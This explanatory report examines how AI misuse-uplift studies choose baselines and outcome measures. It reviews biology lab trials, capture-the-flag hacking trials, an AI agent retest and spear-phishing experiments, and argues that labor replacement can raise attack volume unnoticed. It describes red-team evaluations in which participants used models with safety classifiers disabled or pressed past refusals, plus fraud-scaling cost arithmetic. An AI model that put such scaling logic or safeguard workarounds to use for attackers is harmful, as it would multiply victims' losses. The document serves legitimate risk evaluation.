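# AI uplift studies and replaced attacker labor: how the choice of baseline affects measured misuse risk

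## What does an uplift study compare, and with what?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI model changes people's performance on tasks that stand in for an attack. Researchers give the model to some participants, withhold it from others and compare the two groups' results. AI developers and governments use these results when judging whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and so whether to release it and with what safeguards.

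*Uplift* is the difference that AI access makes to an attacker's results, compared with a stated baseline. The *baseline* is the situation without the model. A related term, *marginal risk*, applies the same subtraction to society as a whole. It is the risk that a model adds to the risk that exists at the baseline:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk at the baseline

The result depends on both sides of the comparison. A model that writes convincing scam emails adds a good deal of risk if nobody else can write them, but very little if many people already write them for a living, at least when the study counts only whether the emails get written.

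Researchers use "uplift" more loosely than these definitions suggest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, count any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute reserves the word for harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes from one model version to the next. The word also implies that AI access improves performance, but some trials find that it does not. For that reason Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call it a misnomer, though they keep it.

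### How researchers run one

Researchers first define a threat by naming an attacker, a goal and a route the attacker could take to reach it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes this as mapping pathways from a model's capabilities to a severe outcome, then identifying the tasks where the model might help. Researchers can't let participants release a pathogen, so they test one or more steps of the pathway instead. If they choose a step because it requires rare knowledge, they will learn about the model's effect on that knowledge barrier, but nothing about its effect on a different step that any competent person could do but that takes weeks.

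Participants should resemble the attacker, so a study of lone amateurs needs novices and a study of skilled groups needs trained scientists. In practice, teams recruit the people they can reach, who are unlikely to include a working criminal group. Paskov and her co-authors interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies, seven of which looked at worst-case misuse, and found that most teams recruited through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most studies of its kind will recruit well-motivated college students who already know how to use AI.

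Researchers then decide at random who gets the model. All but one of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were randomized trials with at least one AI group and one control group. Random assignment evens out skill and motivation on average, so researchers can attribute any remaining difference to the model. This works only if participants stick to the tools they were assigned, which is harder to ensure in AI trials than in drug trials because control participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, while patients can rarely buy an experimental drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, singles out this problem. The developer may also update the model during the trial. Careful teams monitor what participants use and fix the model version in advance.

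The tasks vary widely in realism. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Their tasks include a classroom exercise, planning by red teams (people who play the attacker), work done entirely on a computer, and experiments in a wet laboratory, where participants handle biological material. Laboratory experiments are the most realistic, but they are slow and expensive because staff have to watch every participant to collect data and keep people safe. This keeps samples small.

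A study also needs a time limit, which can determine the result. Suppose a task takes ten hours with a search engine and two with a model. If everyone has twenty hours, both groups finish and a pass-or-fail score shows no difference. If everyone has five, only the AI group finishes, so the model appears to have made the task possible. Only a record of the hours each person spent would show that the model made the task five times faster.

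The outcome measure might be the share of participants who finish, the accuracy of their answers or a grade that experts give to a written plan. If the measure is unsuitable, even a perfectly randomized trial gives what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question". In the same guidelines' template for the final comparison, a sound claim specifies the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the human outcome, the study period and the counterfactual, which is the condition the researchers compared with AI access. Claims that don't fit this template usually go beyond what the experiment tested.

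A finding of "no significant difference" means that the data did not meet a threshold for statistical significance, and a small study can miss a real effect. The guidelines set that threshold at a p-value of 0.005 for novel claims, a tenth of the customary 0.05, so they ask for effect sizes with confidence intervals rather than only a statement of whether the result was significant. Without the interval, a reader cannot tell whether a trial ruled out a large effect or was too small to detect one.

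### The choice of baseline

The control group is the baseline in human form, and researchers have several candidates for it.

| Baseline | What the attacker has without the model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | A browser and public websites, but no AI assistant | Does the model add anything to what this person could find and do online? |
| Pre-AI baseline | Only the tools available before modern AI models | How much have AI models, this one included, changed the danger? |
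| Post-AI baseline | Existing tools plus the AI models already available to attackers | How much does this one release add? |
| The attacker's present workforce | The staff, tools and money of an existing operation | How much of that operation's work would the model take over? |

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes internet search as the typical baseline, explicit or implicit, in uplift studies of CBRN and cyber risks. Internet search is easy to arrange and understand, but it is becoming harder to keep free of AI, because search engines now include AI answers in their results and much online text comes from language models. STREAM therefore suggests that researchers may want to bar the control group from certain search engines or websites. Without such limits, a baseline labeled internet search moves from the second row of the table toward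 the third.

Pre-AI and post-AI baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* defines a pre-AI baseline as one that contains, for example, only 2023-level technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, each model is compared with a world that earlier models have already made more dangerous. If ten successive models each raise expected damage by 5 percent over the previous level, damage ends up about 63 percent higher. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "boiling frog" effect.

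A fixed early baseline avoids the creep, but the Forum points out that it could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on, and that real threats change over the years for reasons unrelated to AI. An argument for the post-AI baseline is that withholding a model may prevent very little if attackers can already download an equally capable one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* accepts comparison with other models as one useful measure but rejects it as the only one, because a developer can withdraw a model it hosts but nobody can recall one whose files are public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that organizations use marginal risk widely but inconsistently, with no shared baseline.

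The last row of the table has the least research behind it. The closest work is in risk modeling, where analysts estimate numbers instead of running trials. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a scenario without language models, using incident reports, case studies and base rates (how often an event has happened in the past), and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios from phishing to espionage. Its baseline assumes no significant use of AI, and its marginal risk assumes that every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. A historical base rate reflects what real gangs achieve with the people they have, which a group of students with browsers cannot. But it counts only events, so somebody would have to collect the hours of work that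 went into each one separately.

### The marginal-risk framework and its treatment of cost

Industries such as nuclear energy and transport used marginal risk before AI developers did. Later work on AI commonly traces the idea to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open foundation models, general-purpose AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) anyone can download. Critics had warned that such models would spread dangerous abilities. Kapoor and his co-authors replied that most of the research behind the warnings had not shown what the models added to the means people already had. They proposed that any analysis of misuse should go through six steps:

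1. Identify the threat: the form of misuse, how it would proceed, and who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models.
3. Establish the existing defenses, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of marginal risk, that is, of what open models add given that risk and those defenses.
5. Assess how easily society could defend against the new risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
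6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Their biological example shows why they compare models with web search. An open language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information is on the public internet, so an analyst who skips the comparison would attribute to the model a danger that already existed. They cite two studies in which language models did not significantly increase access to the information an attack requires, compared with internet access. Information may not be the main obstacle to an attack anyway. The reasoning is sound, and it does not depend on using web search as the baseline. The framework allows others, including a closed model that the developer serves under its own control.

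The framework has no separate step for cost. In step six, the authors mention it by name, saying that forecasts of falling costs for running models would influence assessments of how well misuse works and how far it scales. Elsewhere cost enters indirectly. Step one covers attackers' resources, and step four includes the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, the quantity of which may overwhelm law enforcement. The authors also judge that open models pose considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent, even though Photoshop had long made such images possible, partly because the new tools can produce images of specific people and partly because non-experts find them much easier to use.

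Kapoor and colleagues require more than evidence of a lower cost to establish marginal risk. They graded seven analyses of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. One of the six, by Musser in 2023, gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. They marked its evidence of marginal risk as absent because Musser had not shown that anyone wanted more propaganda, that it persuaded people, or that open models helped it past existing defenses. They also argued that distributing content through fake accounts probably costs more than writing it. They add that such a mark means a study is insufficient on its own, not that it is flawed. Their objection about distribution is strong, because cheaper writing changes little if writing was never the *bottleneck*, the step or resource that limits how many attacks an attacker can complete. But the objection concerns only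 one kind of operation, and it leaves open what to conclude where human labor is the bottleneck.

From this way of thinking comes an argument that recurs in debates over new models, usually in the short form "no uplift beyond internet search". Spelled out, it runs:

- **Premise 1.** People can already get the relevant help from the internet.
- **Premise 2.** People with the model do no better at the task than people with internet search alone.
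- **Premise 3.** A model adds risk only so far as it lets people do better at the task than they would at the baseline.
- **Conclusion.** The model adds little or no risk of this attack.

The first premise mostly explains why the second might be true. Trials have to test the second, and their small samples call for caution. The argument depends mostly on the third premise and what "better" means in it. If "better" means only a higher chance of success or a higher score, a model that brings the same success in a tenth of the time counts as adding nothing. If it also includes doing the task in fewer hours, nobody can assert the second premise until a trial has measured hours.

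Some versions of the argument include a condition about price. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". A capability that attackers can get only by paying a skilled staff does not meet that condition. The Frontier Model Forum's version has no price condition. Under that version, a risk belongs in a developer's safety framework when the model is more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools", such as search engines.

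A claim of "little risk" also needs a unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks, which exist without AI, but requires the increase to be stated in absolute terms. A 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people. The baseline harm from a *known attack*, one with an established method that people carried out before they used AI for it, is often already large, so a small proportional increase can mean many more victims.

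### New abilities and saved work

Whether the attacker can now do something new is a different question from whether the attacker can do the same things as before with less work, but the two have been conflated.

*Capability uplift* means that AI lets an attacker complete an attack, or a step of one, that was out of reach at the baseline. *Labor replacement* means that AI does work attackers could already do or hire people to do, so each attack takes fewer human hours. For example, an imaginary fraud group employs ten people to write to victims, then starts using a model that does the work of nine. The model doesn't let the group do anything new, so its capability uplift is zero, but each attempt takes 90 percent fewer human hours.

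With the same model, a newcomer who had been working alone with a search engine can keep up ten people's worth of correspondence, which he could not do before. Relative to his starting point, that is capability uplift. The model does the same work for him as for the group, but whether that work counts as capability uplift or replaced labor depends on the baseline. An experiment that compares single participants with and without AI resembles the newcomer's situation far more than the group's, so it may count some replaced labor as new ability and miss the rest.

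The outcome measure also has to change with the question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns researchers against relying on speed, because a model can make people faster without making them more skilled. That is good advice for the first question, but a study of the second should look for speed without added skill, provided the finished work is good enough for the attack. The method needs little adaptation. Researchers already run randomized trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity, and a misuse trial could record working hours alongside success in the same way.

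## What have uplift trials found, and what did they record about labor?

Researchers running misuse trials have mostly found small or uncertain gains in the share of people who succeed, and have paid less attention to how much work each success took. Two large trials, one in a biology laboratory and one on hacking exercises, included timings. The timings suggest that AI saves some people time, but they are hard to convert into hours of human work.

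### Biology on paper and at the bench

Early biology studies tested planning, which is cheap and safe to study. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 red-team cells planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have appeared 64 percent of the time. With 15 cells, the study could have detected only a very large effect, and its models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI also published a biology study in 2024. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) groups it with RAND's as research on written planning and information retrieval.

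Researchers still measure uplift by grading written plans. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a team at Amazon and its partners asked people with a little scientific education to plan attacks, either with public tools alone or with a model. Some participants planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it the next. Experts who did not know which group a plan came from graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success. The team confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons. The paper's introduction lists time among the things a model might save an attacker, but its metrics for material uplift do not include hours worked, so the grades could not show whether the model saved time.

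Hong and colleagues tested laboratory work rather than plans. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modeled viral reverse genetics, which means building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used materials that could not cause disease. The three tasks in the core sequence were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing virus particles. Two other tasks tested how well participants could use a pipette and measure RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They worked without human guidance and could try each task as often as they liked.

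The 76 people in the control group had search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and read-only access to forums. The team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, so this baseline was more restricted than most people's daily browsing. Only four control participants later reported using AI for the study. The 77 people in the treatment group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

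Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference is not significant (P = 0.759), but so few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, and a panel of experts and practiced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the control group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

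The results for individual tasks are slightly more favorable to the models. Success rates were higher with them in four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent (P = 0.059). People with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because few people completed each task, Hong and colleagues then pooled all five in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. Under that statistical model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 percent credible interval). They added this analysis after the fact, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance, but it does make a more than 2.6-fold gain unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. They caution against using their results as a worst-case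 estimate, since both the models and people's skill with them continue to improve.

### What the laboratory trial recorded about time

Before they knew who had been in which group, Hong and colleagues specified time to success as an exploratory outcome. They used a statistic called restricted mean survival time:

restricted mean time = the average, over participants, of min(*T*, τ)

Here *T* is the day a person succeeds and τ is the last day of the comparison. Someone who works to the end without succeeding contributes τ days, so failures stay in the calculation. Statistical adjustments account for people who leave early.

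In cell culture, the restricted mean was 33.3 days with models and 39.3 days without, a difference of six days (95 percent interval 1 to 11). For the core sequence, it was about 52 days in both groups. This second result is a poor measure of speed because roughly 94 percent of participants never finished, so nearly everyone in both groups contributed close to the full period and the averages could hardly differ.

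The team also counted tries at each laboratory task (as distinct from an *attempt*, which means one attack on one target). The median number of tries needed to succeed fell from eight to five for pipetting and from four to three for cell culture, and stayed at two for the other three tasks.

The trial gives decent evidence that models helped novices get cell culture working sooner, but no figure for the hours of labor saved. The six-day gap is in calendar time. Participants attended for four hours a day, five days a week, so six calendar days contain about 17 hours of sessions. They spent those hours on several tasks in parallel, so the paper treats completion time as a rough guide to overall efficiency, not as the speed of any one task. Cells also take days to multiply, no matter who is growing them. Participants who failed were counted as taking the full period, so some of the gap comes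 from the higher success rate among those who used models.

Other data from the trial suggest that any saving was uneven. In questionnaires, both groups reported similar effort and frustration. In molecular cloning, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group because the models often proposed wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Measuring progress by submitted requests would have made this look like faster work, although submitting them sooner brought nobody closer to making the plasmid, the ring of DNA that the task required.

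The trial's registered outcomes did not include cost. The team supplied a fully equipped laboratory and excluded the work of setting one up and acquiring materials, so the trial covers only part of the labor a real attacker would have to do.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made stronger claims. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI are almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus than those with only internet access. This need not conflict with the laboratory trial, because writing a workable protocol is only one step towards carrying it out. AISI also judges that plasmid design "might now be streamlined from weeks to days". That would save a lot of skilled work, but the word "might" indicates a judgment rather than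 a measured difference between two groups.

### Hacking with a chatbot

AISI also commissioned the largest test of novices in cyber misuse among these studies. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills. They worked on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system and proves it by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Three of the challenges were attack chains that covered an intrusion from start to finish.

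Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half had no AI access. RAND's summary does not list the tools the control groups could use, so calling this an internet-search baseline would be a guess.

The gains in completing whole attack chains were mostly not significant at any skill level. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that AI narrows skill gaps. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a similar pattern in a hacking contest, where the advantage of AI-assisted teams was largest among the lower-ranked ones, although the teams were not randomly assigned.

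Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The authors call this "onboarding" uplift, some mixture of basic skill and motivation to carry on, and contrast it with a steady boost across all the tasks. The distinction is important for measuring labor. A person who repeats the same attack spends, on average,

hours per attack = (hours spent learning ÷ number of attacks) + hours each attack takes

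Learning may be most of the work for someone who attacks once, but it is very little of the work for a crew that has run the same attack a hundred times. A trial in which each novice attempts an attack chain for the first time measures learning and routine work together. If AI mainly shortens the learning, the trial's result will overstate how much work an experienced crew would save. The trial may instead miss most of the saving if AI mainly shortens the routine work, because few participants get far enough to develop a routine.

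RAND also measured speed among participants who completed a challenge. Novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The measured speeds therefore reflect delays caused by the developers' safeguards, which an attacker with an unrestricted model would not face.

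### Why finishers' times are a weak measure of labor

The figure of 2.2 covers only people who completed a challenge. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but AI access can change who finishes, so comparing finishers' times may partly mean comparing different kinds of people. The figure also leaves out the hours that other participants spent without success, which an attacker would have to pay for.

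A better measure of labor is:

hours per success = total hours worked by everyone ÷ number of successes

An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Ten people work on a challenge with an eight-hour limit, and those who fail use all eight hours. The table compares a group without AI with two groups that each have a different AI model.

| | No AI | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
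| People who finish | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Their times | 4 hours each | 2 hours each | two take 2 hours, four take 7 |
| Average time among finishers | 4 hours | 2 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Total hours, failures included | 72 | 68 | 64 |
| Hours per success | 36 | 34 | 10.7 |

Model A doubles the speed of people who would have succeeded anyway and does not help the rest. The average time among finishers halves, but total hours per success, including the hours of people who failed, fall by only about 6 percent. Model B lets four slower people finish. Their times raise the average among finishers, so AI appears to slow people down, even though total hours per success fall by 70 percent.

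RAND's figure of 2.2 is compatible with either situation. On the easiest chain, novices with AI also finished more often, so the finishers' times may understate the time saved. On the harder chains, almost nobody finished, so there are almost no times to compare. The figure was also not statistically significant, and the true ratio could be well above 2.2 or close to 1.

Hong and colleagues avoided the main problem by including failures in the calculation, but they measured time in days. To calculate hours per success, a team would need to log working hours for every participant, including those who give up.

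### The same challenges with an AI agent

In a RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, using two of Anthropic's newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code is an *agent*, a program in which a model runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, whereas a chatbot only advises a person who does these things. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and model fees for the whole set came to less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

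In the original trial, participants had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025, and they almost never completed the harder challenges. The later study used newer models and also had an agent do most of the work that participants had done by hand.

| | A person does the work, a chatbot advises | An agent does the work, a person oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Models of August 2025 | Aguirre and colleagues: almost nobody completed the harder challenges | Not tested by RAND |
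| Models available by April 2026 | Not tested by RAND | Sperisen and colleagues: the agent solved every challenge |

Together, the two studies show that switching to newer models and running them as agents was enough to turn near-universal failure on the harder challenges into success. They don't show how much each change contributed, because neither study tested older models as agents or novices chatting with newer models. If the older models had solved the challenges as agents, the main obstacle in the trial would have been the novice's role, which was to understand the advice, type the commands and notice what went wrong. If novices had succeeded by chatting with the newer models, better advice alone would have been enough.

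Other tests suggest that newer models account for a good part of the change. Anthropic entered Claude in several hacking contests in the first half of 2025. In one, it solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour but only two more over the next two days. In the qualifying round for DEF CON, one of the hardest contests, it solved none. A model of that period could solve some problems very quickly and still be stuck on others, even when people had little left to do. AISI found that a later version of a single model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. These results make it less likely that removing human work was enough by itself, but they don't settle the question for RAND's challenges, which were different. The effects of using a newer model and removing human work may also depend on each other, because an agent has to carry out a long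 series of steps without losing track, and a weaker model may gain little from being allowed to try.

The retest was not an uplift trial, because it had no participants or control group. Nobody defended its practice systems, and Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include defenders. They also saw one model build on progress that another had made on a target, which saved time and money. If that run is part of the reported totals, a fresh start would have taken somewhat more of both. The main result still holds despite these limits, because the difference between eight hours of mostly failed work and less than an hour of successful work is large.

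The retest is more informative about labor than the trial. The reported time of under an hour is the agent's running time, and RAND describes the human work only as minimal. The $20 covers the models but not the overseer's time. Eight hours of human work would still cost more than $20 at any wage above $2.50 an hour, and eight hours of work by a novice rarely led to success on the harder challenges.

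The agent therefore gave novices capability uplift on those challenges, and there is no unaided completion time from which to calculate labor saved. A skilled intruder could presumably have completed the challenges without the agent, so for that person it replaced labor. The labor saved is the hours the skilled intruder would have needed minus the hours spent overseeing the agent. Neither RAND study provides the skilled intruder's hours, which could be measured by timing professionals on the same challenges.

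## How can automating a known attack score as no added risk?

Saving an attacker's time harms nobody by itself. Victims are worse off only if the attacker uses the saved time or money to do more damage, and whether a study can detect that depends on which part of the harm it measures. Expected harm over a month or a year is the product of four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success

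The *success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* builds its scenarios from the same four factors. Expected harm is the product of these factors, so changes in them multiply. If AI doubles the attempts per attacker and raises the success rate by 50%, expected harm triples.

Researchers who compare completion rates can estimate only how AI changes the success rate, and only if completing the practice task is a fair stand-in for succeeding at the attack. They choose the tasks and the number of participants, so their results can't show whether AI would attract more attackers or let each one launch more attempts. They can't measure damage either, because practice tasks have no victims. If the groups with and without AI complete the task equally often, AI probably doesn't change the success rate much,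 but its effects on the other three factors are still unknown.

### A worked example

An imaginary fraud crew spends $100,000 a month on attempts. Each attempt costs $10 in labor (finding a victim, writing to them and answering replies) and $1 for other expenses, such as web domains and accounts. One attempt in 200 succeeds and takes $5,000 from the victim. The crew then adopts a model that does the same work equally well, which cuts the labor cost to $0.10 per attempt, including the model's fees.

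| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $11.00 | $1.10 |
| Attempts per month | 9,091 | 90,909 |
| Success rate | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Successful attempts per month | about 45 | about 455 |
| Victims' losses per month | about $227,000 | about $2.27 million |

Suppose an attacker with a fixed budget spends $11 on each attempt, $10 on labor and $1 on everything else. Automation cuts the labor cost to $0.10 but leaves the success rate unchanged, so a study that compares success rates finds zero uplift. The same budget now covers ten times as many attempts, and victims lose ten times as much. Even free labor would raise attempts only elevenfold, because each attempt would still cost $1.

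The result assumes that the crew keeps spending $100,000. If it kept the savings instead, it could launch the same 9,091 attempts for $10,000, and its victims would lose no more than before. The result also assumes that the crew can find ten times as many victims who are just as easy to fool, collect money from all of them, and buy ten times as many domains at the same price. Finally, it assumes that other crews don't compete for the same victims and that nobody improves their defenses.

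A constant success rate is perhaps the least realistic of these assumptions. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that a defender may notice any attempt and block that form of attack in future. But the success rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000 to cancel a tenfold rise in attempts. If it fell to 1 in 400, victims would still lose five times as much as before, but an analyst who tracked only the success rate would conclude that AI had made the crew worse at fraud.

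The crew might even choose a lower success rate. At $11 per attempt, it breaks even if about 1 in 455 attempts succeeds, but at $1.10 it needs only about 1 in 4,545. The lower cost lets it make money from people who were previously too hard to fool to be worth targeting, and adding them would lower its average success rate.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) avoids this problem in a calculation for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It gives the additional, AI-enabled attempts a separate success rate from that of established attackers. This rate is lower for the most demanding kinds of intrusion, on the assumption that AI draws in less skilled people who mostly fail. It is higher for the easier kinds, so the estimated harm grows both because there are more attempts and because a larger share of them succeed.

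*Volume uplift* is the increase in the number of attacks launched because of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the term slightly differently, for the increase in attacks that *can* be launched. In the example, replacing labor gives the crew the capacity for ten times as many attempts, but if it chooses to keep the money it saves, it launches no more attacks than before.

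### Where volume drops out of an assessment

A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure the work AI saves people who can already do the task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, recommends choosing tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. If most of the control group finishes, the study cannot find uplift "even if it is occurring". This advice makes sense for detecting new abilities, but a researcher who follows it will never test how much AI helps people who already carry out a known attack.

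The pilot's final pass rates leave out how many tries each group needed per completion. Ten novices had to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a protein, and anyone who failed could try again. After two rounds, three of the five people with internet access alone had completed the steps, compared with four of the five who also had ChatGPT. The internet group had used nine tries, or 3 per completion, and the ChatGPT group seven, or 1.75 per completion. Ten people are far too few to credit ChatGPT with either difference. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, and some second tries began partway through the procedure.

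Scoring a whole attack as one pass or fail can also hide added risk. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, argues in its essay *Offense at Scale* that success rates for complete attacks obscure progress on the individual steps. If a model does the slowest step and people do the rest, the attack becomes much cheaper, but the model on its own still fails the test. The essay offers little data on costs, though its point about scoring doesn't depend on that data.

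A study also fails to measure volume if each participant makes only one attempt. Suppose researchers recruited 150 people to attempt the crew's fraud, gave half of them the model and had each person approach one victim. At a success rate of 1 in 200, they would expect fewer than one success per group and could not tell whether the model helped. If they instead counted how many victims each person could approach in a day to the same standard, they would see a clear difference after one day.

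Researchers also usually fix the participants' time in advance and leave it out of the result, though an attacker has to pay for that time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports both success and time. Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, and spear phishing tailors the message to its target. The team sent emails to 101 people, in four groups. Emails written by human experts got 54 percent of recipients to click, and emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself did equally well, so measured by clicks alone, the tool added nothing to what an expert could do.

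The team then did the tool's work by hand for four targets, taking about 34 minutes to research each person and write the email. The tool cost about four cents per email. At the study's two hourly wages, $34.55 for the United States and $5.47 for Russia, 34 minutes of work costs about $19 or $3. The crew's $10 falls between these figures, so its savings are at least plausible for this part of a fraud. But 34 minutes is the time needed to match the tool's personal research by hand, not the time the human experts spent, since they sent one message to their whole group. The team also did not count the work of turning a click into money. With about 25 people per group, the true click rates could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction even though the measured rates were equal.

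An analyst who has noticed all this can still leave the volume of attacks out of the final assessment by asking whether the threat is new. Some definitions encourage this. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses marginal risk to refer to "new and unique risks", though its definition also includes threats that AI amplifies, and it examines how AI strengthens existing attacks. An analyst who applied only the words "new and unique" would have to leave the crew out, because its kind of fraud is not new.

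Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed a 2023 paper by Hazell on using language models to scale up spear phishing. They marked its evidence of marginal risk as absent because it did not analyze how open models could get past the defenses built into email services and operating systems. That objection concerns the success rate, but Hazell's claim was about scale. The objection would be decisive if defenses stopped every message, because sending more would still reach no one. But if defenses let a steady fraction through, an attacker who sends ten times as many messages reaches ten times as many people without getting better at evading the defenses.

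### How one framework rates phishing

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), both at the technology company Cisco, consider cost and scale in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* and still conclude that AI-written phishing may matter less than test scores suggest. They argue that a model's score on hacking tests measures only one part of the risk, and that an analyst should also ask how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm would follow.

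| Part of the assessment | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Frequency | The model does the task reliably, cuts attackers' costs, lets them pursue many targets at once, requires little expertise or helps them evade defenses |
| Impact | Highly capable attackers who want to do great harm adopt it, it makes a new kind of attack possible, or it opens an attack to many more people |

Phishing fits several of the conditions for frequent use. Models make the emails cheaper to write, almost anyone can use the models, and fluent text may get past filters more easily. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda found little sign that attackers had adopted models on a large scale. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group's count fell suddenly that year, which the group attributed to the closure of a provider of free web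 domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails is probably not what limits phishing, though they allow that attackers might be slow to adopt the technology.

On impact, they note that people could already write such emails, so the attack isn't new. They also judge that AI hardly broadens the pool of attackers, because the email is a small part of an operation that still needs infrastructure and expertise.

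Their argument about the bottleneck is good, and it could support their conclusion whether or not the attack is new. If writing accounted for only $0.50 of the crew's $11 per attempt, making it free would raise attempts by less than 5 percent. The argument depends on how much of the work AI replaces, so it would weaken if AI took over more of the operation.

The argument from novelty is weaker. Suppose a model does nearly all of the crew's labor, as in the worked example. Losses rise tenfold, although the crew commits the same fraud and no new attackers join in. Now suppose that a hundred newcomers each spend $1,000 a month at the new price of $1.10 per attempt. Together they launch 90,909 attempts, as many as the crew. An analyst who looks for a broader pool of attackers would notice the newcomers and overlook the crew, although victims lose the same amount to both.

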